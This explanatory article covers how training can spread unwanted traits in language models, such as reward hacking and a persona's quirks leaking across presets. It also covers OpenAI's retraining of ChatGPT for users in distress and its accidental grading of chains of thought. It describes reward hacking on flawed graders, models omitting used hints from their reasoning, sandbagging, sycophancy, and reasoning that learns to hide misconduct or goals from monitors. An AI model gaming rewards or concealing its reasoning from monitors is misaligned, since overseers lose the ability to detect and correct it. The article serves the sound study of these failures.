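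Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close a prompt is to the model's default persona, the helpful assistant users get without other instructions. They fed 10,000 web texts to each model under each prompt, averaged the activations, and measured the angle between that average and the average without a system prompt. Across 15 training prompts and four behaviours, a larger angle tended to go with less leakage (an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). A provider could measure this angle before training a new preset, though the researchers caution that it can rank prompts but not predict how far a behaviour will spread.

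These models learned from examples, whereas training the Nerdy personality involved a reward. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems, with a system prompt that cast it as an expert Python programmer. The grader was flawed because it let the model write its own test function and gave full marks if that function ran without an error. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking. The original model never did this while giving a wrong solution, but after training it did so in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to resort to reward hacking.

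A behavior rewarded under one prompt spread to all the others tested, and an instruction against it had no visible effect. The Codex instruction was easier to follow because it named the unwanted words. "Reward hacking" is a broader idea, and a four-billion-parameter model may not associate the term with writing a test function.

The researchers' remedy adds a penalty during training. In its fine-tuning form, the quantity to minimise becomes

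task loss + E_x [ D_KL( f₀(· | x) ‖ f_θ(· | x) ) ]

Here f₀ is the original model, f_θ the model in training, and x a request without a system prompt. D_KL measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The model can learn the new style under the training prompt, but the D_KL term penalizes any change in its default responses. When Qwen was trained on goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, this penalty lowered its mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. In the programming experiment, a related penalty cut reward hacking to at most 0.2% under all four prompts and kept most of the gain in accuracy. For an optional preset, such a penalty looks like a better precaution than deleting words afterwards, if it also works in large models.

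Another approach is to ask for the unwanted trait in the training prompt, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) introduced this idea, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding that it works better when the prompt elicits the trait more strongly. By that reasoning, a Nerdy prompt that asked for goblins outright might have limited their spread better than one that asked only for playfulness. The method is unreliable, though. In Zhao and colleagues' programming experiment, it left reward hacking at 23% to 45%, depending on the prompt.

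### Finding a trait without a telltale word

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins with a text search, which is rarely wrong and can be run on a huge number of responses. A habit such as giving in to pressure or neglecting to mention a risk has no fixed vocabulary, so a provider would need a second model to judge each response, and that model would make mistakes. Suppose a trait rises from 1 to 2.75 in every 10,000 responses, the same relative increase as for "goblin" after GPT-5.1. A judge model that wrongly flags 1% of responses would flag about 101 per 10,000 before the change and 103 after it. Ordinary variation would hide this difference unless the sample was enormous.

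Grouping responses by preset would help, because a trait may be far more common under the preset for which training rewarded it. The provider could then repeat OpenAI's reward audit, using the judge's labels instead of words, to check whether any reward favours responses with the trait. Both steps require somebody to have thought of the trait first. The goblins were noticed because people found them odd, and users are less likely to complain about a habit they enjoy or don't notice.

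Filtering the training data is also harder when no particular words reveal a trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, told small models in a system prompt that they loved a certain animal or felt a certain emotion, then asked only for lists of numbers or symbols. The models wrote some characters slightly too often. When the researchers banned the most overused character, another took its place in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format. This happened in none of the 24 runs with neutral prompts.

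Traits that came from fine-tuning, by contrast, showed up mainly as the animal's name, and banning the first fragment of the name was enough to stop them. OpenAI's word filter may therefore work well on goblins, although a habit that extends to raccoons and pigeons seems broader than a push toward one word. A word search may also miss some of this habit. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* shows the picture GPT-5.5 produced when OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters, and it looks more like a goblin.

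Kim and Choi also trained new models on the filtered lists. Even the widest ban they tested only reduced the transfer of the animal preference to about a quarter. A company that reuses its models' outputs would therefore do well to test the next model for the trait, even after removing every example where a person or a judge can see it.

Such a test is most reliable when the trait has effects that a program can check. Zhao and colleagues could count reward hacking without a judge's opinion because they had correct tests for each problem, which the flawed grader did not require the model to pass. A provider could check some other traits the same way. For example, it could plant an error in a document and record whether the model mentions it with each preset and with no preset.

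## Retraining ChatGPT's replies to people in distress

In October 2025, five months after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to reply better to people who showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, or who were becoming too attached to the chatbot. This problem was harder than the goblins, which OpenAI could find with a text search, because no list of words separates a good reply to a suicidal person from a bad one. The retraining targeted the type of response, and OpenAI had recently changed how it trains models to choose a type.

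### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used to train its models to either answer a request in full or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this could fail with a question about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When the question read like an engineering problem, OpenAI's o3 model answered with specific components and values. When the user asked for the same information more bluntly, o3 refused in one sentence. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained for safe completion, withheld the figures even for the engineering version of the question. It pointed to the standards for professional displays and offered a circuit template without numbers.

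The training begins with supervised fine-tuning. A reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, then gives a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, or a refusal with a reason and an alternative. OpenAI discards unsafe results, removes the policy from the prompts, and trains the new model on the remaining examples, including the written reasoning. The new model learns to apply the policy even when the prompt doesn't contain it.

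In the reinforcement learning that follows, one score between 0 and 1 measures how well the response keeps to the safety policy (s), and another measures how helpful it is (h). The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A response can earn a high h without doing what the user asked, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. The table uses invented scores to compare the product with a simple average.

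| Response to a dangerous request | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| General guidance and an alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Averaging the helpfulness and safety scores would rate full instructions almost as highly as a flat refusal, because their helpfulness makes up for the danger. Multiplying the scores gives them zero, but in borderline cases it still lets helpfulness make up for some lost safety. A response with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7 earns 0.63, slightly more than the safe guidance in the table, so results in these cases depend heavily on how severely the safety grader marks small violations.

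To isolate the effect of safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. The reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Automated graders scored it slightly worse on openly malicious requests about crime, but its unsafe responses were generally less harmful.

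These experiments covered crime, erotic content, hate and private data. Someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts may not be asking for anything dangerous. A policy on dangerous information is then little help in deciding how to reply, so OpenAI first had to write down what a good reply would be.

### Defining a good reply

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's "taxonomies", guides that explain what each kind of sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should reply. For delusions, the model should take the person's fear seriously without confirming the belief. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT tells the user that no aircraft can insert thoughts into their head, suggests a few calming exercises, and asks whether they would talk to a professional, a friend or a doctor. If someone prefers ChatGPT to real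 people, it should stay friendly but encourage them to see others. It should recognize both indirect and explicit signs that someone may be suicidal, and direct them to help such as a crisis line.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI may have used the ideal replies as examples for fine-tuning and the taxonomies as instructions for automated graders, but it did not publish its training method.

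The update began to reach users on 3 October, over three weeks before OpenAI revised its public Model Spec. The 27 October revision added guidance on delusions and mania and a section on respecting people's ties to others.

### What improved, and compared with what

OpenAI's main claim was that undesired responses fell by 65–80% in live traffic. The company also reported results from hard test sets and from a review by clinicians, who compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the previous GPT-5.

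| Area | Live traffic: fall in undesired responses since the 15 August GPT-5 | Hard test set: compliance, 15 August GPT-5 → new model | Expert review: fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% (677 responses) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% (507 responses) |

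OpenAI reported percentage reductions for live traffic but not the underlying rates, so a 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. For self-harm, it credited "additional safeguards" as well as the improved model, so retraining alone may have achieved a smaller reduction.

The hard test sets contained more than 1,000 conversations for each area. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models had handled badly, which tends to exaggerate a new model's improvement. If two equally good models each failed at random in 10% of conversations, the first would score 0% and the second 90% on a test made up only of the first model's failures. The real distortion must be smaller, because the August model passed some of the tests and because different models often fail on the same conversations.

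It is also somewhat unclear what the scores mean. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives essentially the same figures for mental health and emotional reliance, but describes them as the share of responses without disallowed content. A reply can contain no disallowed content and still be of little use to the person receiving it.

The clinicians seem to have found less improvement than the automated grading indicated. For psychosis and mania, the automated figures imply that undesired responses fell by 89%, from 73% with the August version of GPT-5 to 8% with the October version, while the clinicians found 39% fewer with the October version than with GPT-4o. Both results could be right if the August version was much worse than GPT-4o in this area, or if the two reviews used very different conversations. OpenAI published no blind expert comparison of the August and October versions,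 which would have settled the question.

The experts agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time. Two people who each rejected half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, so the experts' agreement was at best about halfway between chance and perfect. Even a model that followed the taxonomies perfectly would therefore give some replies that a competent clinician would reject.

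The addendum also lets readers check for side effects. Most other safety scores rose, but the score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. The fall in accuracy could be chance, but the rise in invented answers probably isn't. OpenAI did not explain the rise, and the new version may have contained other changes. Because the questions are emotionally neutral, the test doesn't measure whether accuracy falls further when the user is sad, as it did in some of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models.

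OpenAI published no October figure for the opposite mistake of giving a crisis line number to someone who is just having a bad day. A model could make this mistake often and still score very well on all three measures in the table.

### Switching models in mid-conversation

Before retraining GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI tried to solve the same problem with routing. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

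Users noticed the switching before OpenAI announced that it had begun. According to lex-au's personal web page *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an investigation posted on X on 27 September showed ChatGPT passing messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day, OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed that the company was testing a safety router. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that the system decided separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. A sad message might therefore go to the safer model and the next one back to GPT-4o.

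Paying users objected that they could not turn the routing off and often could not tell when it had happened. One, quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose the model that suits their tolerance for risk. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber wrote that the model they were routed to was more limited and disrupted ongoing work. The Decoder reported that harmless emotional messages and questions about the model's persona also triggered the switch. It pointed out that Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" covered far more than the acute distress mentioned in September.

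The complaint about secrecy seems stronger than the complaint about routing itself. Anthropic also passes some requests to another model, but it shows the user a notice. OpenAI may have worried about how a distressed person would react to such a notice, though Turley did not give this as a reason.

With the October update, the router would send sensitive messages from non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant instead of GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI said that GPT-5 Instant, which replies faster, now handled these messages equally well. A user who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner could still get a reply from another model at an emotional moment. Routing also complicates outside research, because a tester who selects GPT-4o in the app may be grading a different model's replies.

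### Ten false alarms for every real case

Routing and monitoring both need software that recognises a crisis, and the rarity of crises makes this difficult even for a very good detector. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is a true case. A detector has 99% sensitivity, which means that it flags 99% of true cases, and 99% specificity, which means that it leaves 99% of other conversations alone. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are true cases and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the remaining 99,900, which is 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9%. As a formula:

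share of alarms that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

Here π is the share of true cases, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. If π falls to 1 in 10,000, about 1% of the same detector's alarms are correct. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or 1 in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

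This may be why the router switched so many people with harmless messages to another model. Ten unnecessary switches for each person in danger are arguably acceptable when the only consequence is a more careful reply, but that rate of false alarms would be too high for the notifications that OpenAI planned to send to parents of teenagers in acute distress. For such steps, a provider can have a person check each alarm or set a stricter threshold, though the stricter threshold also misses more real cases.

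Rarity also makes it hard to count the affected users. The detector in the example flags 1.098% of conversations, eleven times the true share of 0.1%. A provider can correct for this by subtracting the false alarms it expects, but only if it knows the detector's specificity very precisely. If it believed the specificity was 99.05% when it was actually 99%, its estimate would rise from 0.1% to 0.15%.

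OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these into about 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the others, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warned that the percentages might change significantly as its methods improve, so a later rise or fall could result from new detection methods instead of a change in users or the model.

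### Risk that builds up over time

A detector that reads one message at a time will also miss danger that appears only in context. An ordinary question about medicines, for example, can signal danger if the person wrote an hour earlier that they could not go on. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update that trained ChatGPT to use such earlier signs within a conversation.

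OpenAI added safety summaries to carry context from one conversation to the next. These are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, written by a separate model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long it should remain relevant.

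In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI did not give the starting rates or say whether these are percentage points, so the results are hard to compare with the October scores. In October it had already claimed over 95% reliability in long conversations, which would leave no room for such gains, so the 2026 tests must have been different or considerably harder.

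This time OpenAI checked for overreaction, and users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to someone for reasons they never see, and the announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct the summaries.

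### Tests by other researchers

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond as a user gradually deteriorates. In November and December 2025, they sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month, from a lonely, sleepless man who slowly becomes psychotic and starts to include the AI in his delusions. Four trained psychology students rated when each model began to treat his experiences as a possible clinical problem. The researchers counted the days on which each model advised him to take a break from chatbots.

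| Model | First clinical framing | Stable clinical framing | Days with advice to step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

GPT-5.1, which followed the October model, detected the problem much earlier than GPT-4o. But it never advised the man to step away, and it kept offering itself as a source of support. In OpenAI's published example, which is somewhat similar, ChatGPT recommends professional help, then adds "Let's keep talking" and asks what feels most frightening.

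Whether this is a fault is debatable. A chatbot that has become part of someone's delusion is a poor companion, but an isolated person may have nobody else to talk to that night. Sterna and colleagues also criticise Haiku 4.5 for medicalising the conversation too early. They ran one script once per model, so the exact days could easily change in a second run, but the difference between never and 23 to 28 days is too large to dismiss for that reason.

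*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found a similar gap between noticing danger and acting on it. Clinicians employed by Spring Health rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They faulted a chatbot for failing to flag a potential risk in only 1.5% of ratings on that point. But in 53.3% of ratings on the next step, they saw a high potential for harm because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. These figures are for all three models combined, not for GPT-5 alone.

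Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* describes a study in JAMA Psychiatry that tested replies to single messages. Researchers sent 79 statements suggestive of psychosis and 79 neutral ones to GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT, and two clinicians rated the replies. All three versions often replied inappropriately, or only partly appropriately, to the psychotic statements. GPT-5 did better than the free version, according to JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Because of that overlap, the figure in the title of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, probably compares the free version's replies to psychotic and neutral messages rather than the free version with the paid models. None of these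 reports establishes whether the study tested the October update.

Later models have not improved in every respect. 404 Media reported that GPT-5.2 was among the safer models, and GPT-4o among the riskiest, in long conversations with a user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. But *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5 answered 12% of self-harm prompts harmfully, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. It mainly compares these models with Ash, a rival mental health chatbot that answered 0.4% harmfully, so its choice of test calls for some caution. Still, both later models did worse than GPT-5, which is a reason to repeat the October evaluations on each new model. OpenAI has promised to do this by adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests before release.

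Developers who can't retrain a model can try giving it instructions instead. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which simulated conversations with adolescents, a prompt that took account of the user's age cut the failure rate on the safety criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%. Even with this prompt, the chatbots failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases.

eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* concluded that OpenAI was making progress but that ChatGPT-5 was still far from safe in a crisis, and reported calls for regulation and independent evaluation of such systems. The Decoder saw a conflict of interest, since the humanlike warmth that puts vulnerable people at risk also keeps users coming back. It cited a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. OpenAI says ChatGPT can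 be a supportive place to talk while guiding people toward friends, family and professionals, and that its work on this is unfinished.

None of these tests measures what happened to real people. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 17 of them in a first psychotic episode. The researchers write that this rate converges with OpenAI's figures, but the similarity means little because they counted patients with a documented illness over more than three years, while OpenAI counted possible signs among its users in a single week.

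Staff recorded 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were presumably growing over that period, so the timing doesn't prove that GPT-4o was the cause. The records run to April 2026, but 28 cases are far too few to show whether the October update helped. Bergson and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask psychiatric patients about AI use, and that future studies include the chat logs.

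## Rewards on answers and the reasoning that monitors read

The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies to people in distress judged what a user would see. A reasoning model also writes a chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI uses other models to check it for signs of misconduct. In May 2026, the company disclosed that it had accidentally scored the chain of thought for some of its reinforcement learning rewards, including in models already in use.

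### Why developers read the reasoning but try not to grade it

In March 2025, OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* described a training run in which a reasoning model had to make a software project's tests pass. GPT-4o checked the model's work for reward hacking, such as subverting the tests, and was much better at detecting it when shown the model's reasoning than when shown only its actions and outputs.

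OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains why the reasoning should be informative. Training rewards the answer, so the model can write whatever helps it get there without being penalised for an incriminating thought. This changes if the grader reads the reasoning. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task twice and admits it in its chain of thought only once. A grader that sees only the code gives both attempts the same score, but one that also sees the reasoning may mark down the attempt with the admission. Training then reduces admissions, but not necessarily cheating.

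OpenAI's rule against this is slightly weaker than a ban. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says the company aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought.

Models leave things out of their reasoning even when nobody has graded it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which models received hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. A monitor that reads the chain of thought therefore has an incomplete record, and the worry is that grading the reasoning removes more from it.

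### Accidental grading in released models

Some of OpenAI's rewards come from graders, language models that read a transcript of a training attempt and score it. In some runs the transcripts included the chain of thought. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* dates OpenAI's disclosure of this to 7 May 2026 and lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. The earliest of these, GPT-5.1, had been in use for about six months, since November 2025.

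For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored only 1.5% of the training samples. OpenAI found the problem after building a system that automatically detects this kind of grading and applying it to past training runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of OpenAI's report, wrote the main outside account, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review does not specify which qualities the graders scored, so it gives no reason to think that tuning for tone or format in particular caused the problem.

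Anthropic had made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had also affected Opus 4.6, on a smaller scale.

OpenAI looked for damage in three ways. First, it compared scores from graders with and without access to the reasoning. These agreed about as often as scores from two versions of the grader without access whose prompts differed slightly. Second, it tracked its monitorability score over the affected stages of training and found it fairly constant. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score was again unaffected. Third, it ran experiments that deliberately graded chains of thought to see how much grading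 it takes to change them. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had, and the reasoning did not change substantially in the ways OpenAI measured.

Rerunning the training was the strongest of these tests because it was the closest to an ablation. OpenAI did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, presumably the model whose reasoning matters most for monitoring.

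### What Redwood accepted and what it doubted

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. It ruled out a large, easily measured effect.

All three tests could still have missed a small effect on rare but important reasoning. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected samples, the model mentioned that it wanted power, and that the grader gave it a worse score only then. With 1.5% of all samples affected, this would happen in 15 of every million samples. (The review's own figure is ten times higher because of a multiplication error.) The graders' average scores would hardly change, and neither would a monitorability score based on other behaviour. But the reviewer guesses that the whole training run was ten trillion tokens, in which case 15 in a million would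 be 150 million tokens, possibly enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such goals.

Redwood put the chance that something like this had happened at roughly 3%. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The staff may have read enough transcripts to know that the model never wrote such things. The company's experiments on deliberate grading do not resolve the question, because they tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a habit of occasionally mentioning a bad motive might disappear faster or more slowly than those properties change.

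If the scenario were true, Redwood thinks a monitor would probably still catch the model when it tried to do damage, because the model would need to reason about the action. But OpenAI would have lost early evidence that the model had bad goals. Later models could also learn to leave such goals out of their reasoning, since the company trains them partly on the outputs of earlier ones.

Whether readers find the report convincing depends on how much they trust OpenAI. The company added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication, but the reviewer said the case would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favourable evidence. OpenAI did not release the data behind some claims, and it treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as a trade secret. The reviewer also warned against focusing on accidental grading, because ordinary rewards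 on the answer may affect the reasoning more.

### How to score monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a model's relevant behaviour from what it can see, here the chain of thought. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete, because a monitor can fill in some missing steps itself. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. Monitoring fails if important information is missing or the monitor cannot interpret what is there.

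In December 2025 OpenAI published a suite of 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. Some change one thing in the model's task, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the result that a program can check, such as whether the code cheats.

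The suite's main score is called g-mean². It multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. For hints, the difficulty is that nobody knows which individual answers the hint caused. The metric estimates this by comparing answers with and without the hint. In the form used in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), it is

g-mean² = min(1, f / R) × TNR, where R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

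Here p₁ and p₀ are how often the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint, and R is the estimated share of hinted answers that the hint caused. The monitor flags a share f of the hinted answers. TNR is the share of the other answers given with the hint present that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 100 times without a hint and chooses B 20 times. With a hint that points to B, it chooses B 80 times out of 100. The hint accounts for about 60 of those 80, so R is 0.75. A monitor reads the reasoning and flags 45 of the 80, so f is 0.5625 and the first factor is 0.5625 / 0.75 = 0.75. The monitor does not flag 18 of the 20 responses that did not choose B, so TNR is 0.9. The score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. If further training made the model mention the hint less often and the monitor flagged only 24 of the 80, the score would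 fall to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, even though the model followed the hint just as often.

*Learning to Be Monitored* shows that the first factor is an upper bound on the share of real cases caught. In the example, about 20 of the 80 responses would have chosen B without the hint. If all 20 were among the 45 that the monitor flagged, it caught 25 of the 60 that the hint caused, or 42% instead of 75%.

Chance can also distort the score. OpenAI samples each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and at first it kept every problem where the change seemed to have some effect. But when a change does nothing, about half of the estimates still come out above zero, and the score then penalizes the monitor for missing an influence that never existed. In April 2026 Guan and colleagues introduced a stricter rule. They use 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect is real, requiring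 it to exceed 1.96 standard errors, and calculate the score from the other 40%. Using separate samples prevents the chance variation that helped a problem pass the test from also affecting its score.

The new rule corrected one of OpenAI's own results, from a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Late in a training run, the model had almost stopped sandbagging, which left little to detect and made monitorability seem to drop. The new rule marks those later results as too unreliable to report.

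*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, offers a simpler check, in which a language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. A provider could run this check on ordinary conversations after each update. It measures how readable the reasoning is by default, so the researchers present it as a way to supplement, not replace, tests with models that try to hide something.

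### What OpenAI's suite found

Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than those that saw only actions and answers. Monitorability changed little over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and rose in the early steps. One exception was sycophancy, which tuning for tone has made worse before. OpenAI's models scored very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can recognise sycophancy from the reasoning. A provider that adds a reward for pleasant answers therefore shouldn't rely on the chain of thought to show that the model has begun to flatter people.

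Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, so reasoning effort affects safety as well as speed and cost. OpenAI cut ChatGPT's default thinking time in January 2026, and Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March. Both changes probably gave monitors less reasoning to read, though neither company published a measurement of this.

OpenAI found that a smaller model with more reasoning could often match a larger one with little reasoning and be easier to monitor, but it needed more computing. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax". Another option, which takes less computing, is to question the model afterwards with its reasoning still in the conversation, for example by asking whether it did anything "sketchy". This helped most when the model had reasoned only briefly. The useful information appeared mainly in the new chain of thought and less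 in the reply.

### How a reward on the answer can change the reasoning

Hiding the chain of thought from graders does not fully isolate it from the reward. A model writes its reasoning z in response to a prompt x, then its answer y, and receives a reward R that depends only on y. A basic form of reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction

E[ R(y) · ( ∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z) ) ]

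The first term makes the reasoning that led to well-rewarded answers more likely, and the second makes those answers more likely after the same reasoning. The model needs the first term to learn to reason better, but that term also strengthens any reasoning that tends to lead to answers the grader scores highly.

Suppose a provider rewards answers that sound confident, giving them a reward of 1 and all other answers 0. Before training, the model expresses doubt in half of its chains of thought. When it does, 20% of its answers sound confident, compared with 80% when it doesn't. In the idealised form of training that Shapira and colleagues used to analyse sycophancy, with a training strength β of 3, the share of chains of thought that express doubt falls from 50% to about 23%, even though the grader never reads them.

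By the same calculation, a reward for bullet points would not affect the doubts if the model were equally likely to use bullet points whether or not it had doubts. So the risk should depend on how closely the rewarded feature is connected to the model's reasoning. Layout usually has little connection to it, and tone has more. The risk from rewarding short answers could be low or high, since a model that has found three problems needs more room to report them.

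Reasoning and answers also come from the same weights, which is enough for a habit learned in one to appear in the other. Similarly, the Nerdy reward increased mentions of goblins even in responses without the Nerdy prompt.

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, July 2025) found such spillover in language models trained with reinforcement learning in simple artificial environments and penalised for some property of their output. In one case, the penalty applied when a model mentioned in its answer that it had completed the task by a certain kind of cheating. The model also stopped mentioning this in its reasoning, although the reward never applied to the reasoning and the information was relevant to the task.

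Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, praised the work in a comment but saw many caveats. The cheat was so easy that the model hardly needed to reason about it, so it could leave the cheat out of its chain of thought without doing worse. With only one task, the model could also learn a trick that works only there. Where a model needs its reasoning to succeed, rewarding correct answers should encourage it to keep that reasoning in the chain of thought.

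The experiment penalised admissions of misconduct, which are very different from a style preference such as fewer bullet points. It shows that a reward on answers can also affect the reasoning, but not how much this happens when a company tunes a large model for length, format or tone. A provider could measure that by comparing monitorability before and after a style update.

### Possible remedies

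One remedy is to apply a style reward only to the formula's second term, so that it changes how the model phrases an answer without crediting the reasoning. A correctness reward would still apply to both terms. The style reward could still affect the reasoning through the shared weights. One suggestion in the discussion of *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* was to reduce this effect by giving the model separate vocabularies for reasoning and answers.

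Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to repair the reasoning afterwards. They add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own answer, in the sense of mutual information:

I(z; y | x) = E[ log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) ]

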